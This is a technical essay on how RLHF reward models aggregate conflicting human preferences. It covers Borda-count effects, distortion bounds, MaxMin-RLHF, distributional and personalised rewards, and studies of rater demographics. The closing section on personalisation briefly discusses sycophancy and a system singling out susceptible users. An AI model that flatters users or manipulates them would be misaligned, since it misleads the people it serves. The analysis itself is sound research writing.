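Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the people comparing answers want different things, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The result applies to any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as whether the user is an expert. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

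An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose users also compare A and B with a link to the manual (answer C), which is worth 0.5 to everyone. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model now scores B above A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Users could also change the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If the experts falsely claimed to prefer the link to the explained answer, B's average would drop to 40% and A would score highest again.

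Even when people disagree, pooled comparisons normally rank answers by average value, provided individual opinions scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. Errors can arise when one answer divides people more than another, as A does here. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants, most of them from richer families. Most of its feedback favours other content over information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on that feedback makes the assistant mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

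More comparisons would not solve the problem if people always choose the answer they value more. An expert who values B at 0.8 and one who values it at 0.1 would both vote for A if they value A more. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by their average value using only such votes. A model fitted by least squares to users' actual values would learn the averages, but star ratings only approximate those values, and thumbs ratings depend on how good each person thinks an answer must be to earn a thumbs up.

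### How much value can be lost

Comparisons reveal more about how strongly people prefer an option when their choices are less consistent. Suppose each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β, so that a higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, experts pick A over B 73% of the time and beginners pick B 99% of the time, so B wins 56% of all comparisons. The experts choose less consistently because B is only slightly worse for them. At β = 10, the experts pick A 88% of the time, and A wins 53% of all comparisons.

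Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this model of choice to calculate how bad the outcome can get. They define distortion as the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value that a training method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the value they might have had. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

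(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope from 0 to β. The curve flattens as differences in value grow, so comparisons give too little weight to strong preferences.

For example, suppose β = 5 and one answer is worth 1 to a fifth of users and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0.1 to the majority and nothing to that fifth. The minority almost always votes for its favourite, and the majority votes against it 62% of the time, so all comparisons end almost exactly even. Yet the minority's favourite is worth 0.20 on average, and each of the others is worth 0.08. Even with unlimited data, a training method could not identify the most valuable answer.

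Gölz and colleagues also proved that the distortion of an ordinary pooled reward model is at most the square of that factor, provided there is no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0.2 more | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper limit for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
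| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the distortion much worse. Suppose annotators mostly compare A and B with a third answer that the assistant almost never writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons well and the direct comparison between A and B badly. The penalty prevents the policy from switching to the third answer, so it chooses between A and B using scores that may be in the wrong order. Here the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

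Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by looking for a maximal lottery, described earlier, among the permitted policies instead of fitting a reward. The result at least ties with the permitted policy that has the highest average value, which limits how much value users can lose. Its distortion matches the best possible guarantee, with or without the penalty.

These bounds describe the worst case, and real populations may lose far less. Gölz and colleagues point out that the bounds also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with different tasks. In principle, the top model could give its users much less value on average than a lower-ranked one.

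### What happens to a small group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a pooled reward model predicts the choices of a majority and a minority. GPT-4 simulated the users, following instructions that gave the two groups different preferences. The last column below weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Weighted average |
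|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

With a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1, the reward model picks the minority's rejected answer more often than its preferred one. Training a policy on that reward would push it away from what the minority wants. Yet the weighted average accuracy is slightly higher than when the groups were equal in size, so a company that tested its reward model on a representative sample of users would not notice the problem.

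### Penalising disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and training minimises

loss = −ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

whenever a rater chose A over B. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the ordered probit model. If an answer beats weak rivals less reliably than its mean would suggest, the model can explain this with a larger σ. A second version drops the bell curve and gives a probability to each of several fixed values.

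The team tested both versions on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models had no labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison, but they still detected the mixture. The answers themselves explained a much smaller share of the variation in value for the combined data (0.53 in the bell-curve version) than for either half alone (0.89 and 0.77).

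The researchers then looked at prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. To penalise disagreement, they scored each answer by the value it would exceed 99% of the time, which is μ − 2.33σ for a bell curve.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
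| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious model scored the harmful answer higher about half as often as the ordinary model did, but its accuracy was two points lower. Both cautious versions did worse than the ordinary model when judged by their mean scores, so the improvement came entirely from the penalty. The team didn't train an assistant on these rewards.

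This method takes few resources, and a company doesn't have to know who its users are. But a bell curve doesn't show whether an answer is terrible for a few people or excellent for a few. Suppose an answer is worth 1.0 to a fifth of users and 0.5 to everyone else. Its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.2, so its cautious score is 0.13. An answer worth 0.5 to everyone would score 0.5 and be chosen instead, although nobody prefers it. Fixed values avoid this error in principle, if the model can learn them accurately from comparisons.

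### Raising the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained the policy to help whichever group currently gets the lowest reward. Their objective is to find the policy π that maximises

min over groups *u* of E[*r*_*u*(*y*)] − λ · KL(π, π_ref)

where *r*_*u* is the reward model for group *u* and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The groups don't need labels. The algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its own users, and repeats. With two groups of 30 simulated users, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. Each policy update then uses only the reward of the group that is worst off at that moment.

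The team trained the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 this way for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model. The MaxMin policies won 54.5–60% of comparisons in every group. Policies trained with a single reward model and a 10-to-1 majority won 54–56% among the majority but only 45–46% among the minority. However, the MaxMin policies appear to have been trained on equal groups, so it is fairer to compare them with single-reward policies that were also trained on equal groups. Those won 52–54% in the groups treated as minorities in the other runs, compared with 55.6–60% for MaxMin. The test used only 50 prompts, so these gaps are suggestive at best.

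The majority lost almost nothing in these tests, but that isn't guaranteed. In the coding example, always giving B is worth 0.8 to experts and 1.0 to beginners. The max-min policy gives A one time in six, which brings both groups to 0.83. The experts gain 0.03, the beginners lose 0.17, and the average falls from 0.88 to 0.83. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether fairness to the worst-off group matters more than overall value.

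Deciding which group is worst off is also technically difficult. Rewards learned from comparisons have no zero point, so adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. A company could set each group's average score for the old model's answers to zero. The method would then help the group that has gained least since the old model, which may not be the group with the worst answers.

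Small groups are also a problem because a reward model trained on few comparisons is inaccurate. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin needs the minority to supply roughly 20% of the data before its results approach parity. To address this, they split each reward model into two parts. A shared layer learns from everyone which features of an answer matter, and each group's own data determines only how much weight to give those features.

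The tests used short film reviews, where the minority wanted positive reviews and both groups valued brevity, and school maths, where the minority wanted step-by-step explanations and both groups valued correctness. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
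| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A policy trained with the minority's true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.42 on maths. Sharing helps most when the minority is tiny, but on maths it did worse than MaxMin once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because by then the minority had enough data of its own. Mukherjee and colleagues designed the simulated groups to have something in common, which favours their method. They also used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

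Max-min training also needs extra data to identify the worst-off group. In one analysis, the number of comparisons sufficient to do this grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures the gap between the worst-off group and the next. Halving Δ multiplies that number by 16.

### A separate reward for each group

Both methods still produce one policy for everybody. If a company can recognise a user's group, it can use a different reward for each group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this, called Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF), on 60 simulated raters. Twenty wanted concise answers, 20 wanted detailed ones and 20 wanted technical ones. PA-RLHF describes each rater by the content and length of the answers they preferred, sorts the raters into three clusters, and trains a small reward model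 for each.

Accuracy in predicting the raters' choices rose from 46.9% with a pooled model to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The gain in accuracy is plausible, but the evidence for a smaller gap is weak. The test set was a quarter of the 971 comparisons, or about 80 per group, so chance alone could easily move the gap by several points. The pooled model did worse than a coin toss, so it was an easy baseline to beat. All three groups were the same size, although the paper describes one as the majority. The team did not train a policy on any of these rewards.

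Sorting people into separate groups becomes awkward when the groups overlap. Someone can be a beginner, a Swahili speaker and over 60. A separate model for every combination of ten such traits would split the data into as many as 1,024 pieces. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids this split. Each group has a weight, along with a probability for each possible answer. A user gets a weighted mixture of the probabilities from all the groups they belong to, and the algorithm updates each of those groups after the user makes one comparison.

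With enough data, the resulting policy satisfies the best possible distortion bound in every group at once. The error grows slowly as groups are added, with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Reaching a given precision for a group with 2% of users takes about 50 times as many comparisons overall as reaching it for the whole population. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means the group loses almost nothing.

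The team tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, turning each person's ratings into a single comparison for training. They measured results for six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. With the algorithm, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08. With Nash learning for the whole population, the figure was 1.28, meaning the best single mixture of coffees would have given the worst-served group 28% more value than Nash learning did. Picking a coffee at random did better than Nash learning, at 1.12. The population-wide methods raised average value by making several groups worse off than random choice would have.

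Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer. The algorithm handles one prompt at a time with a fixed list of answers. The company must also specify the groups in advance and know which group a user belongs to each time they ask something. Brodkey and colleagues also proved that groups unrelated to preferences bring no improvement in the worst case.

### Real raters who disagree

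Most of these experiments simulated the preferences, the groups or both. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

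Ratings differed by gender, politics, race and age. Men found answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives found them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants did. People aged 51–60 rated answers 41% less helpful than those aged 18–30 did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression and are probably differences in odds, which would make the gaps smaller than they sound. If half of women rated an answer above some level of toxicity, 18% lower odds would mean that 45% of men did.

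The team then fine-tuned seven models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters on ratings from different groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored their outputs. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 5.0 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 4.7 points higher in models trained on White participants' ratings than in those trained on Black participants'.

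The experiment shows that changing who rates the answers changes the model, even when the answers and the training method stay the same. It doesn't show that some groups give better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini applied its own idea of toxicity and emotional awareness, which may be closer to the views of some groups than others. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but experts also have their own point of view.

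Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. More negative numbers mean a larger reduction relative to the model before fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded to a whole point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgement | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

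Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Having more training examples may explain part of the difference, since majority vote turns about three ratings into one, but it can't explain all of it, because averaging also combines the ratings into one and worked nearly as well. Averaging preserves some information about dissent. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, the majority vote is 2 and the average is 3. The result is good evidence against majority vote, but it doesn't show that a reward model has to be trained on each person's rating separately.

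Finer scales also reduced toxicity more. The five-point scale cut it by 0.242, the three-point scale by 0.225 and the two-point scale by 0.198, so the five-point scale's reduction was 22% larger than the two-point scale's. The researchers made the coarser scales by merging answers from the five-point scale and, for the two-point scale, discarding the neutral ones. They didn't ask anyone to choose between a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, so the experiment measures the information lost in merging, not how people would use those buttons.

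The choice of training method mattered more than either of these. In a test that combined toxicity and emotional awareness, Direct Preference Optimization cut toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. All the prompts in Ali and colleagues' study concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training, chosen because it produces offensive text. People are especially likely to disagree under these conditions. The differences could be smaller on ordinary requests or with much larger models.

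### Who defines the groups

In the same data, a person's demographic group was a poor guide to their judgement. Agreement on toxicity among women, men, liberals, conservatives, Black participants and White participants, measured within each group, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A separate reward model for each of these groups would still average over a lot of disagreement.

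Grouping raters by nationality has the same weakness. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to questions on local topics were acceptable, with three people judging each of the 107 questions. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support. A reward that selects one winner would discard the other acceptable answers. In one of the paper's examples, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

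Chua and colleagues attribute this pattern to different cultural and historical frames, but their figures don't require that explanation. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each judgement had independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The finding may mostly show that yes-or-no ratings don't distinguish between acceptable answers. The two dates don't call for two policies either, since one answer can give both and explain the difference.

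Grouping people by what they prefer, as MaxMin and PA-RLHF do, suits the purpose better than grouping them by who they are. But someone still has to choose the number of groups, and the clusters can be wrong. PA-RLHF's clusters only partly matched the true groups (scoring 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match), even though the researchers had given those groups clearly different preferences. Clusters also make it harder to hold a company accountable. A regulator can ask how an assistant treats Swahili speakers, but what "cluster 3" refers to may change with the next update.

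### Personalisation

Personalisation treats each user separately, so it doesn't need group boundaries. In the coding example, experts would get A, beginners would get B, and the average value would rise to 1.0 without making anyone worse off. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a single reward serves an average user who may not exist, and cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks.

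The simplest way to personalise an assistant is to put the user's stated preferences and past conversations into the model's input. This requires no training but leaves less room in the input for other text. A company can also train a small set of extra parameters for each user, or represent each user as a list of numbers, with similar lists for people with similar tastes. A personalised reward model can combine a part shared by all users with a part specific to each user.

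Thumbs ratings alone provide too little data for most of this. At the 0.6% response rate of Google's developers, someone who has sent 1,000 messages has given about six ratings. A system that estimates a person's tastes from six ratings must rely mainly on what similar users liked, so it again faces the problem of deciding who counts as similar. Asking users directly is more efficient. An expert can turn off explanations with one sentence, and the company doesn't have to infer that preference from ratings.

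Gârbacea names filter bubbles, locked-in values and psychological manipulation as the main dangers, and proposes bounded personalisation, in which the same safety rules apply to everyone. Sycophancy may be the hardest danger to bound. Ratings from people who dislike flattery offset those from people who enjoy it in a pooled reward model, but not in a personal one. A personalised system could also single out susceptible users even more easily than the simulated policy described earlier, because it records what each person likes.

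A natural boundary is to personalise style but keep one standard for facts and advice. A company could let users choose the length, tone and technical level of answers, and train correctness and safety on a reward that ignores who is asking. This boundary is clear for code but less clear in conversations about relationships or beliefs. A user who gives a thumbs-up whenever the assistant takes their side in a quarrel produces the same kind of data as a user who likes short answers. A company could check whether personalisation has affected the assistant's advice by describing the same quarrel from each person's point of view, using the same user's profile, and seeing whether the assistant sides with the narrator both times.
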